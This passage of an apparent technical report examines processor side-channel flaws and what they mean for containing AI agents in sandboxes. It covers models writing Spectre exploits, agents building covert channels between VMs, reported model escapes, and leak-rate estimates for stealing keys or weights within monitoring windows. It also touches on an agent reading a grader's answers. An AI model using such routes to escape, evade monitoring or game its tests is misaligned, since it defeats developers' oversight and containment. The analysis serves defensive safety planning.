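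One example shows why the agents needed the check. They found that the simulated chip read data faster in order than in shuffled order, and wrongly concluded that it was prefetching. They had three chances to correct the mistake, but each time they repeated the same kind of measurement with small changes, so they never tested another explanation. With the check in place, the system detected that an essential measurement was missing. The agents then took that measurement and reached the right answer.

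The results are fairly good evidence that a model can measure a chip, and weaker evidence that it can explain the measurements without outside checks. They are no evidence about whether a model would suspect a flaw on its own, because the agents were not looking for flaws and the researchers supplied the questions, which they based on known Spectre attacks. The researchers have not yet tested the system on Intel, AMD or Arm processors, which run most of the world's servers and are generally more complex than the two RISC-V chips.

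### Making an attack reliable

Attack code for most well-known processor flaws is public, but it often fails on a different chip. Timing varies between designs, and a small mistake in the code can stop the leak without causing an error message. Adapting an attack normally takes an expert a lot of trial and error.

Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026), in *uGen*, had language models write working versions of known attacks. They tested three models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, on several processor designs. In the best case, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a working version of the first form of Spectre in every run. Qwen3-Coder reached an 80 percent success rate on an older type of cache attack. The researchers reported one success that cost $1.25 and took less than four minutes.

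These are the best results, and they depended on help from the system, which gave the models notes it had built by comparing their failed attempts with working attacks. In one test, the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered. They had Qwen3-Coder write the Spectre attack for an Arm server processor, and counted a run as a success if the code recovered at least half of the secret bytes. The complete system succeeded in seven of ten runs. A single agent with every measurement tool but no notes never succeeded, and a version with the notes but without the specialized measurement tools succeeded once.

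The agent without notes also misjudged its own failures. When a mistake in its code kept it from recovering anything, it often blamed the processor's protections or noise and stopped. Fogh faced a similar difficulty with Meltdown. A model searching for an unknown flaw would face this difficulty constantly, and nobody could give it notes from a working attack.

The study therefore provides substantial evidence about how models can use known flaws, but little about whether they can find new ones. It shows that a model with good notes can do in minutes some of the work that makes published attacks hard to reuse, so operators can rely less on that difficulty for protection. The researchers also chose the victim code, so the model did not have to find a weak spot in a real kernel or hypervisor.

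The models were old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the other two came out in mid-2025. Newer models would probably need less help, but the study cannot show how much less.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an August 2026 test in which a newer agent could not reliably exploit hardware flaws, even with the host's processor fixes switched off, but escaped a standard virtual machine through software flaws. Because the agent had an easier way out, its failure with the hardware does not show what it could have done with more time.

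In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a test in which agents were asked to try passing test secrets between separate virtual machines through shared hardware, and succeeded. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that in most runs the agents were told which channel to use or given the coding scheme. The agents used a known effect, but the test is direct evidence that models can get a covert channel working. It is weaker evidence on whether copies of a model would settle on the same channel and code without help, which most runs did not require.

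### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

Models have done much better at finding flaws by reading code, including, in one case, code that runs close to the hardware. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that models at the two companies independently found a critical flaw in EDK II. Most hardware makers use this open-source code to build their firmware, the software that runs before a computer's operating system loads.

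The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, was in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network. The code had miscalculated a length since April 2008. An attacker who could reach a machine as it started this way could crash it. An attacker who also knew the exact firmware version could run code on the machine before the operating system loaded. Google's researchers used the flaw in a laboratory to start an unapproved operating system despite Secure Boot, a check that should have blocked it.

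Google's system, built on its Gemini models, cross-checked possible flaws and removed duplicates before passing the rest to engineers. Anthropic used an unreleased research model, which worked from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. The model also wrote a fix and tests, and Anthropic's researchers checked both before sending the fix to the EDK II project.

The flaw may have been easier to find than its age suggests. The code had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 the project ranked it as its most urgent unmaintained package. However, researchers had disclosed nine flaws in the same package in January 2024, so people had recently examined at least part of it without reporting this one.

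Fixing the flaw took longer than finding it. Google found the flaw in May 2026, and Anthropic found it in early September. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), the EDK II project added the fix on October 15. It published its advisory a week later and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10. Each server maker then had to build the fix into new firmware for its own machines. HPE, one of the largest, dated its corrected versions November 11 to 13. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

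Anthropic's model found the flaw about four months after Google's, while it was still secret. An attacker with a similar model could have done the same. If capable models make such repeat discoveries more common, long embargoes will become riskier.

#### Why silicon is harder

Firmware like EDK II is an easier target than a processor because a model can read its source code. The mistake is visible there, and it is one of the oldest kinds in programming. Anyone can also test a suspected flaw by running the code on an ordinary computer, where a crash is clear evidence. Intel and AMD keep most of their processor designs secret, so a model outside those companies has to infer how a chip works from noisy measurements.

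Such a flaw may be an intended behavior rather than a mistake. The behavior behind Spectre was an intentional feature that Intel had documented. A model that is good at recognizing common programming errors may not be good at seeing the danger in a feature like that.

Some processor flaws, however, are easier to look for in text. The C910's design is public, and chip makers can let models read designs that are kept secret. *ProcReverser* cites another system that uses AI agents to search design files and documentation for security flaws. Such searches could help makers find leaks before they sell a chip, while they can still change the hardware.

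Many fixes for processor flaws are also public software. A reader of the Linux source could see the gap between Safe RET's cleaning step and the return that follows it, and could also see that Linux did not flush the branch predictor before QEMU ran. Knowing that these gaps were dangerous required a good understanding of processors, but finding them did not require measuring a chip. If a model can suspect a flaw of this class, it seems likely to start with code that patches earlier flaws, though none of these studies tested that.

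### The problem of testing on old flaws

Testing a model on a chip with a known flaw may not show whether it could discover one itself, because it has probably read about the flaw. Researchers publish papers on these attacks, vendors publish advisories, and working code is often available. A model asked to examine an unpatched Intel processor from 2017 would need no insight to think of trying Meltdown.

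All three models that Dipta and colleagues tested had training data running to at least October 2023, more than five years after Spectre became public. Qwen3-Coder still failed in every run when it had no notes, so training on text about an attack did not enable it to carry one out. A failure on an old flaw can therefore be informative, but a success is harder to interpret because it may show memory and programming skill rather than an ability to discover new flaws.

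Running the test also reveals that there is a flaw to find, which gives the model a reason to keep going after a failed attempt. People looking for new flaws have no such assurance, and most promising ideas turn out to be wrong.

Researchers can avoid some of this by testing a model, without internet access, on flaws published after its training data ends. TONTOU would qualify for a model trained on data from before August 2026, but it builds on Inception, which would be in that model's training data. The test may still be fair, since Trujillo and Yan also knew about Inception. A bigger problem is that few major flaws appear each year, and each is useful only until newer models are trained on data that includes it.

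The researchers hid the settings of a processor simulated in gem5, so a model could not answer questions about those settings from memory. They could also plant a flaw in the simulated chip to test whether a model can notice and explain a leak. But somebody would have to think of the flaw first, and it would probably resemble known ones.

### Whether a model has already found one

None of these studies or agent tests reports that a language model discovered a new Spectre-class processor flaw. The closest result is the leak in AMD's division unit, which a conventional testing tool found.

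A model seems more likely to make the first discovery with such a tool than by reasoning alone. The tools can produce more odd results than people have time to investigate, and someone has to separate real leaks from noise and new flaws from known ones. The agents in *ProcReverser* did related work with reasonable success when something checked their evidence. Automating more of that sorting could speed up discovery even if models never become good at suspecting flaws from first principles.

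An AI model could also have found such a flaw already without the public knowing. Advisories usually credit the people or organizations that report a flaw, who may not say what tools they used. AI developers have stronger models than the ones in these studies, and Anthropic's firmware discovery came from a model it had not released. An embargo can last almost a year, as Downfall's did, so a flaw that a model found in the spring of 2026 could still be secret in December.

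## What the record means for an AI held in a sandbox

A developer who runs a capable model in a sandbox has to decide how much to rely on the sandbox's boundary without knowing whether a person or a model has already found a way through it. Developers justify such decisions with a safety argument, which is a case that running a system will not cause serious harm. The simplest such argument is that the AI can do no serious harm because nothing it does can cross the boundary.

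The history of processor flaws gives a reason to reject that version:

1. Boundaries between programs that share hardware have failed repeatedly.
2. The flaws responsible were in the hardware for years before anyone published them.
3. The fixes often left part of the problem in place.
4. AI models are getting better at the work of finding and using such flaws.
5. A safety argument for a capable AI therefore cannot treat the boundary as sound.

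A developer who treats the sandbox's boundary as sound is assuming that it will never fail. A sandbox that might fail can still be useful, but the developer has to estimate how likely a failure is and work out what the AI could do after one.

### How well the steps hold up

The evidence that hardware isolation has failed repeatedly is very strong. Between May 2025 and September 2026, researchers published five attacks that stole data from machines with their normal protections on: Branch Privilege Injection, L1TF Reloaded, VMScape, TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse. Each complete attack worked only on certain processors running certain software, so no single machine was exposed to all five. Researchers also seldom publish failed attempts, so this list doesn't show how often a determined attacker gives up, but any one of these attacks is enough to disprove the assumption that isolation never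 fails.

A server with every public fix installed can still have flaws that haven't been made public. In January 2025, a fully patched server running QEMU on an AMD Zen 4 processor had the transient scheduler flaws, which AMD announced that July, and the flaw behind VMScape, which became public in September. Both could let a guest read data from outside its virtual machine, and the server's owner had no way to know about either. A machine bought today probably has undisclosed flaws too, because new attacks keep appearing, but nobody can check for them until they are published.

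The claim about fixes is true only in a modest form. Page-table isolation stopped Meltdown, and retpoline still protects many machines. But *Spectre Side Channels*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists the attack scenarios that developers have anticipated and warns that the list "may not cover all possible attack vectors". An operator can check that the fixes for the listed scenarios are running, but for any others there is nothing to check.

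The evidence about AI models is the weakest part of the record, since nobody has publicly reported a language model discovering a new Spectre-class flaw. But human researchers have already shown that a skilled team can break the hardware boundary, so this gap matters less than it might seem. It is still uncertain how soon the AI inside the sandbox will be as capable as such a team.

A developer also has to choose a sandbox before knowing how capable the finished model will be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations of its analysis. One is that models might have stronger "covert capabilities" (the ability to act without anyone noticing) than the company believes. Another is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

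### Reading memory is not escaping

Someone can accept this history and still think it matters little for containment, because most of the attacks only read memory. An AI that reads its host's memory is still inside its sandbox. It cannot run code on the host, and the operator can stop it by shutting down the virtual machine.

People who describe every leak as an escape exaggerate the danger. How much the AI gains from a leak depends on what it reads and whether it can use that information. A password for a cloud account is of little use to an agent with no network connection, but very useful to one that can reach the login page.

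Some secrets are useful to an agent even without a network connection. If the program that grades the agent's work runs on the same host, the agent might read the expected answers and pass a test it would otherwise fail. The developer would then overestimate the model's ability. If this happened during training, the developer would also reward the model for stealing data.

Rowhammer is an exception because it changes memory. GPUBreach and GPUThor gave the attacker control of the host, which is an escape. Both required the attacker's program to run on a particular kind of graphics card, so an agent without access to one could not use them. Phoenix used ordinary memory to take administrator control of a desktop computer, but did not show that the attack could take over a server from inside a virtual machine.

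### How much a slow leak can carry

Many of the attacks are slow, which protects large files. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. At the 32 bytes per second that VMScape reached, reading a terabyte would take about 990 years. But reading a 32-byte key would take one second once the attacker had located it.

The table divides the amount of data by the published leak rate of four attacks.

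| Leak rate | 32-byte key | 1-megabyte document | 1 terabyte of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte per second (L1TF Reloaded) | 32 seconds | 12 days | 32,000 years |
| 32 bytes per second (VMScape) | 1 second | 9 hours | 990 years |
| 5.6 kibibytes per second (Branch Privilege Injection) | 6 milliseconds | 3 minutes | 5.5 years |
| 503 kilobytes per second (Meltdown) | Under 0.1 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 23 days |

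These times leave out the search for the data, which can take far longer than reading it. VMScape needed about 18 minutes to find and read a key, and L1TF Reloaded took an average of 14 hours. The table also covers only known attacks. Meltdown was nearly 16,000 times as fast as VMScape, and nobody can say where an undiscovered flaw would fall in that range.

A thousand copies of a model, each reading a different part of the weights at 32 bytes per second, would need about a year to read the terabyte. But each copy would have to run on a machine that held the weights in memory, and developers normally keep the weights off the machines that run sandboxes. The copies would also have to send the data somewhere. Stealing a large model through a slow leak is therefore implausible if the developer has arranged its machines sensibly.

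Stealing a key is much more plausible, and a key can make the leak rate irrelevant. If the key opens the storage system that holds the weights, and the agent can reach that system, the agent can copy the weights at network speed.

Monitoring helps more with large thefts than with small ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In that hour, an attack reading 32 bytes per second could collect 115,200 bytes, the size of 3,600 32-byte keys. The response is easily fast enough to save the weights, but too late to save a key that the agent had already located.

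The hour also begins only if the monitoring detects something. Neither Google's systems nor Amazon's detected L1TF Reloaded during several months of experiments. A laboratory has an advantage over a cloud company because it can read its agent's commands and, in OpenAI's case, inspect the model's internal activity. An agent that writes an unfamiliar timing program may look suspicious even if the processor shows no sign of an attack.

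DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that most of the covert channels its agents set up between isolated machines were slow and would be difficult to exploit. A slow channel makes it hard to move large files, but it could still carry short messages.

### Easier ways out

An agent trying to escape its sandbox would probably do better to attack the software than the hardware. The agent that Trail of Bits tested did attack the software, but it failed to escape Firecracker, Amazon's smaller replacement for QEMU.

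Ordinary mistakes can be easier still to exploit. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. In three of them, a misconfiguration had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and the models' behavior. The Stack, a technology news site, describes a talk in which an OpenAI engineer argued that microVMs were the best boundary for agents running untrusted code. The site reports that while OpenAI was strengthening that boundary, it paid too little attention to a vulnerable connection across it.

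A developer with limited time should therefore deal with configuration and software first. But giving hardware a lower priority doesn't make the sandbox any more secure. If an agent can get out more easily through software, the developer has even less reason to assume that the sandbox will hold.

As developers correct configurations, remove unnecessary services and replace large programs with small ones, the processor will account for a larger share of the remaining risk, and developers cannot rewrite the processor. An agent may also be able to combine hardware and software attacks, because a hardware leak can help it exploit a software bug.

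### The lack of known criminal use

Criminals have had access to demonstration code for Meltdown and Spectre since 2018, but public reports have not established that they use it. Early evidence of such use was weak. Grooten (2018) explained in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre* that the testing organization AV-Test had collected almost 140 files related to the flaws but believed most were demonstrations rather than malicious programs. SecurityWeek later reported that someone had uploaded working Spectre attacks to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Experts disagreed about whether this increased the danger.

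No criminal campaign using these attacks has been confirmed in more than eight years, which is good evidence that they are hard to make profitable. It is weaker evidence that nobody has used them, because they leave few traces and a careful attacker would not announce a success.

Criminals also have plenty of alternatives, so few need to spend months learning how a branch predictor works. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was available (zero-days). The count was 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

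An agent in a sandbox is in a different position from a criminal, who can choose among many victims but usually has to get code onto a victim's machine before attacking the processor. The agent already runs code on the machine and doesn't pay for the computing time, but it has to get past one particular boundary. Criminals' choices are therefore a poor guide to what a capable agent might try, though they suggest that an agent with only ordinary hacking skills would fail.

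### Machines shared with no other company

VUSec says one reason people doubt that these attacks matter in practice is that the attacker must share a processor with the victim. A laboratory can own its machines or rent whole ones, so that no other company's programs run beside its agents. This would have prevented the theft that VUSec demonstrated on Google's cloud.

Even with other companies moved to different machines, the agent still shares its machine with the hypervisor, and often with monitoring programs, passwords for internal services and the sandboxes of hundreds of other agents. A cloud company worries mainly about what one customer can learn about another. A laboratory that worries about its own model has to protect its own secrets, and moving other companies elsewhere doesn't protect them.

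A laboratory that rents whole machines may also have to install hypervisor fixes itself. If it thinks of the machines as private, it may be more willing to turn protections off for speed, but doing so is unsafe on a machine that runs an agent's code.

The argument for private machines is strongest when each agent has its own machine and that machine holds nothing worth stealing. Few laboratories could afford this for the millions of sandboxes they use in training, but they might be able to afford it for a small number of dangerous tests.

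### Why two layers can fail together

Developers rarely rely on a single boundary. UK AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers, runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. This is safer than a container alone, but how much safer depends on whether one flaw can defeat both layers.

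As a hypothetical example, suppose each of two layers has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. Now suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance of a processor flaw that defeats both layers at once. Each layer's total chance of failing is still 1 percent, but the chance that both fail is at least 0.5 percent, which is at least 50 times as high as when the failures were independent.

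More generally, let s be the chance of the shared flaw and q the chance that a layer fails for a separate reason of its own. The chance that all n layers fail is

s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

Adding layers reduces qⁿ but does not change s. The table continues the invented example, in which q is also about 0.5 percent.

| Arrangement | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| One layer | 1% |
| Two independent layers | 0.01% |
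| Two layers with a shared flaw | 0.5% |
| Three layers with the same shared flaw | 0.5% |
| Two layers with a shared flaw, and an independent safeguard that fails 10% of the time | 0.05% |

A third layer on the same machine adds almost nothing here because the shared flaw defeats it too. But a much less reliable safeguard that fails for different reasons reduces the risk by a factor of ten.

Real processors have flaws of this kind. One variant of Branch Privilege Injection reached the kernel and another reached the hypervisor, and a container inside a virtual machine depends on both boundaries.

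Some flaws defeat only one layer of isolation. Meltdown, for example, got past containers but not full virtualization. Others defeat more than one layer, and nobody has measured how much of the total risk comes from them. Until someone does, a developer should not multiply the failure rates of two layers on one machine as if they were independent.

Machines can also fail together. If 1,000 servers each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a year, their operator would expect about ten failures a year and could learn from the first. If the risk instead comes from a flaw in a processor they all use, nothing happens in most years, but about once in a century all 1,000 are vulnerable at the same time. The operator can then infer much less from a long quiet period.

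OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems, recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal. It warns that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". The report adds that accidental gaps often appear when people make several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so one round of checks is not enough. Processor flaws make independence hard to achieve, because a company can write separate software for every control and still run all of it on the same model of chip.

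Monitoring from another machine is more independent of the sandbox, but it works only if someone or something acts on the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that in September 2026 the company's monitoring caught a model getting around its network restrictions within 15 minutes. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Detection, acknowledgment and shutdown are parts of one safeguard. If each part hypothetically works 99 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the safeguard works only about 97 percent of the time.

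### What the laboratories rely on

In August 2026, OpenAI described three safeguards that support one another: monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and security measures that limit what a model can reach. The company had designed its new network controls so that compromising one job or supporting service would not by itself give an attacker access to the internet or other internal networks. This design applies the principle that no boundary is sound, at least to networks.

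These measures delayed OpenAI's training and raised its costs. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models.

The September incident led to another pause, this time an 11-day halt to training, evaluations and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. In October the company described a new offline environment for training and evaluation. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the company's most advanced models will no longer have internet access during training. An agent that steals a password through a processor flaw will then have fewer places to use it, although the flaw itself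 will remain. DIGIT adds that OpenAI worked with the developers of gVisor, Kata Containers and the Docker project to address flaws that its tests had found.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, assigns different safeguards to different stages of a model's life. During research, the main safeguard is a sandbox. Once employees start using the model, the company puts more emphasis on alignment tests and close monitoring. OpenAI noted in October that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training, so the developer relies most on the sandbox at the stage when it has the least reason to trust the model.

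In its August risk report, Anthropic's first claim about misalignment (model behavior that goes against what the developers intended) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic discusses sandboxing and the protection of model weights much later, in an appendix on measures that block harmful actions.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had claimed, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

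A developer can argue that a sandbox will contain a model because the model isn't capable of exploiting processor flaws. This argument holds even if the processor is flawed, but it no longer holds once the model becomes capable enough, and the developer has to recognize when that happens. Few published tests have examined whether models can attack processors, and some used models that were more than a year old. A developer who waits for a clear result before strengthening the sandbox may already be running a model that can escape it.

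## Stronger forms of separation and what each leaves open

A laboratory can strengthen a sandbox without waiting for a test result. It can buy some remedies today, while others exist only as research designs. Most reduce speed or cost money, and no single remedy prevents all three of reading, changing and signalling.

### One machine per agent

A laboratory could give each agent its own physical computer. No other agent would then share its cache or memory bus, which would end the covert channels between virtual machines and prevent thefts like the one described in L1TF Reloaded. Rowhammer could damage only the agent's own data and its host.

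VMScape would work just as well on a private machine, and GPUThor could still take control of the host. But that host serves only one agent, so the operator can shut it down and lose little.

Amazon's Dedicated Instances run on hardware reserved for one customer, but AWS says they may share it with other virtual machines from the same account. A laboratory that runs all its agents from one account would keep other customers off the hardware, though its agents could still share a server. A Dedicated Host lets the customer choose which virtual machines run on a server, so the customer can put just one there. A bare-metal instance has no hypervisor.

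One agent may also leave something behind on a machine for the next agent that uses it. AWS uses a security chip to deal with this risk when a bare-metal machine passes from one customer to another. A laboratory that owns its machines has to solve the problem itself, and reinstalling the operating system may not be enough if an agent has changed the firmware.

The main drawback of giving each microVM its own computer is cost. A DeepSeek server holds up to 800 microVMs, so this would take up to 800 times as many machines, although they could be much smaller. A cheaper compromise is to rent half a server. According to AWS, on a typical Intel server with two processors, a virtual machine half the largest size does not share the last-level cache (the large cache that many cores use) with any other virtual machine. This closes the fast cache channel but leaves other parts of the server shared.

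*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes building the separation into the processor. Some cores would run only the AI, and others only the hypervisor. Each group would have its own caches and main memory, and the AI's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the AI's cores, inspect their memory and clear their hidden state. The two sides would share only a small region of memory for requests to devices.

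This design would prevent most of the host-to-guest leaks described so far, because they depend on the host and guest sharing a core or its caches. But it would require new processors. It is also meant to contain the model itself, whereas most laboratories run the model elsewhere and put only its code in the sandbox.

### Leaving nothing worth reading

An operator can also accept that an agent may read its host, and keep valuable data off that host. In Tracekit Box, for example, the host holds the real passwords and adds them to outgoing requests. If a separate machine held and added the passwords, an agent that read the host's memory would not find them. The operator would have one more machine to maintain, and each request would take slightly longer. The attack demonstrated in VMScape would not have exposed a disk encryption key if another machine had handled the encryption.

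A host must hold its guests' memory, but the hypervisor doesn't need constant access to all of it. In *A Secret-Free Hypervisor*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the map of all physical memory from Xen. Their version treats data as secret unless a developer has marked it as safe to share. When the hypervisor needs a piece of a guest's memory, it maps that piece temporarily.

The design fully stops attacks like Meltdown and Spectre because the secret isn't in the tables. It does not stop attacks like L1TF that collect data left in caches and buffers, so an operator still needs core scheduling or something similar. It would have stopped L1TF Reloaded, though, because that attack needed the hypervisor to load another guest's data into the cache first. The researchers behind the attack told SecurityWeek that either a secret-free hypervisor or address space isolation would have prevented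 it.

The new design performed comparably to Xen without any fixes. Some operations ran up to 37 percent faster than in Xen with its default fixes, because the new design made several of those fixes unnecessary.

Linux has been slower to adopt the idea. *More efficient removal of pages from the direct map* (Corbet, 2026) reports that patches to remove guests' memory from the kernel's map had been circulating since July 2024 and were still not in the main kernel in March 2026. The kernel maps memory in very large blocks for speed, and removing parts of a block breaks it up. The processor's cores also have to discard their stored address translations after each change, which is slow. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference present address space isolation as a defense against VMScape too, once it covers ordinary programs such as QEMU.

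None of this prevents Rowhammer from changing memory, because the attack doesn't use the hypervisor's tables to reach its victim. None of it prevents signalling either.

### Switching off shared cores

Turning off hyperthreading stops leaks and covert channels that depend on two programs using one core at the same time. It was one of the remedies for the Loongson flaw. Combined with a cache flush every time a guest resumed, it would also have stopped L1TF Reloaded.

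Turning off hyperthreading reduces the work a machine gets done, but by less than half, because the two programs sharing a core were competing for the same circuits. Amazon keeps hyperthreading on but doesn't let two customers use a core at the same time. On its cheaper "burstable" machines, customers can take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the previous customer's traces in between.

Programs that take turns on a processor core can still affect each other if one program's data remains in the core when the next one runs, as the guest's branch predictions did in VMScape. Turning off hyperthreading also leaves the memory bus and the last-level cache shared.

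Hertogh and colleagues point out that even with hyperthreading off and the cache flushed every time, a guest on a chip with L1TF can still use the flaw to read its own data. This can reveal where the guest's memory is physically located, which the host normally hides. An attacker could use this information for Rowhammer.

### Small hypervisors

Firecracker leaves out every emulated device that its users can do without, which gives an attacker fewer bugs to exploit. That may explain why the agent in Trail of Bits' August 2026 test could not escape it. Leaving out devices also makes Firecracker less compatible, since some software depends on devices it does not provide.

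Firecracker still relies on KVM, the hypervisor code in the Linux kernel. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes a bug, found by a researcher at Terra Security, that could make KVM keep using a piece of memory as a guest's translation table after the kernel had released that memory for other purposes. A guest could then fill the table with its own entries and reach any physical memory on the host.

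The researchers read about 127 gigabytes from inside their own virtual machine on a DigitalOcean cloud server. In a separate test on their own server, they changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. The attacker needed administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

A secret-free hypervisor would not have stopped this attack, because the guest reached the memory through its own table rather than the hypervisor's. A private machine would have kept other customers' data out of reach.

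The bug affected only AMD hosts that let a virtual machine run another virtual machine inside it. Many cloud companies were safe because they had not turned on that feature, which supports the case for removing features that agents don't need. A 2022 security fix for an earlier bug in the same feature introduced this one, and nobody reported it for almost four years.

A small hypervisor gives an attacker less code to exploit through Spectre but does little else about processor flaws. Firecracker's designers advise operators to turn off hyperthreading and apply the kernel's processor fixes.

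### Processors that do not guess

A processor that never ran an instruction before knowing it was needed and permitted would be immune to Meltdown, Spectre, L1TF and every attack on branch prediction.

It would also be slow, because it would spend much of its time waiting for main memory. This may matter less for agents than for most programs, because an agent's sandbox can spend much of its time waiting for the model's next command. If that share were 80 percent, which is within the range Amazon measured, a processor three times slower would make the whole job take 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times as long. That is a large increase, but some laboratories might accept it for their most dangerous tests.

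A simple chip does not necessarily provide this protection. Many simple processors still predict branches, including the RISC-V chips found vulnerable to Spectre. Even a processor without speculation has caches and shared memory, which two programs could use to signal each other. Rowhammer would still work, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

### No network connection

Cutting the network doesn't close any of the leaks inside a machine. It limits what an agent can do afterward with anything it steals.

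Agents often need outside software and information, so an operator has to copy these in or provide a restricted connection. A restricted connection can again give the agent a way out. The operator also has to take the agent's results out, and an agent could hide information in them, much as Lampson's program could hide it in the bill.

Software that blocks connections can fail or be misconfigured, as at Amazon and Anthropic. *Guillotine* therefore also proposes a device that physically disconnects the datacenter's network cables. This is a strong measure if somebody uses it in time, but it can't recover data that has already left.

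### Confidential computing protects the wrong side

Cloud companies also sell confidential computing, which encrypts a guest's memory so that the company running the host cannot read it. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The technology is designed to protect a trusted guest from a host that may be hostile, whereas containment has to protect the host from a guest that may be hostile.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a paper by employees of a confidential computing company, explains the design. A small security processor on the chip creates a separate encryption key for each guest, and the hypervisor never receives it. The chip encrypts the guest's data before sending it to main memory. It also keeps a table of which guest owns each page of memory, and checks the table to detect tampering by the hypervisor. In a step called attestation, the security processor signs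 a report of the software the guest started with, so that a remote customer can check it.

Putting an agent inside an SEV-SNP guest would do nothing to stop the agent from reading or changing its host. It would also make the agent harder to watch, because the operator could no longer inspect its memory from outside. The operator could still shut the guest down, since SEV-SNP does not guarantee that a guest keeps running.

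A laboratory could use the technology in reverse, putting its valuable programs in protected guests and the agent in an ordinary one. The programs' memory would still be encrypted if the agent took over the host, and the agent could not read it through an attack like the one on KVM. But AMD does not claim that SEV-SNP stops side channels, and the laboratory would be relying on it to withstand an attacker who already controlled the host. Researchers broke that protection several times in 2026.

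#### StackWarp

The stack engine in AMD processors helps track where a program keeps its working data. An undocumented setting turns it on or off. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found that a hypervisor could change this setting from one thread of a core and make a protected guest on the other thread use the wrong location for its data.

The researchers used the attack to recover a private key, log in without a password and gain administrator rights in two ways. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), written for the researchers' own institute, describes the result as a complete takeover of the virtual machine. The attack needs hyperthreading, so turning hyperthreading off would have prevented it.

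The setting exists on Zen 1 to Zen 5 chips, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the first two generations of its EPYC server processors as unaffected, presumably because they do not support SEV-SNP. AMD released a microcode fix in July 2025, six months before the flaw became public. It rated the flaw 3.2 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs high privileges on the host. Needing such privileges makes an ordinary flaw less serious, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect guests from attackers who already have them.

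#### Mior and Skyfall

Mior, which became public in November 2026, attacks SEV-SNP while the server is starting. The security processor must fill in the table of memory owners before any guest runs. Researchers at ETH Zurich redirected its writes to a graphics card they controlled, so part of the real table stayed empty. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, explains that the processor's start-up checks still passed.

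The hypervisor could then change the protections on any guest. According to The Hacker News, the team read and wrote a protected guest's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious guest produce the attestation report of a harmless one, so a customer checking the report would have trusted the wrong software.

Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the server's firmware, as well as a device such as a graphics card. AI servers often have graphics cards, but control of the firmware is harder to get, and an agent that had taken over only the host's kernel would not automatically have it. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected. AMD planned to give server makers the complete fix in December.

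Skyfall only reads data. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a protected guest fail to start, the processor leaves some of the guest's saved data in its cache. The hypervisor can then read that data with a technique that builds on the transient scheduler attacks. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to the way AMD's chips predict where data is in the cache. The chips use a short code computed from the address, and two different addresses can have the same code.

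The team recovered a disk encryption key, but they had changed the guest's software to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could use a known technique to run the guest step by step until the key appeared.

#### Other evidence, including on Intel

The attestation reports had already failed on an earlier AMD server chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted the root secret behind the chip's signing keys, and anyone with that secret can forge reports.

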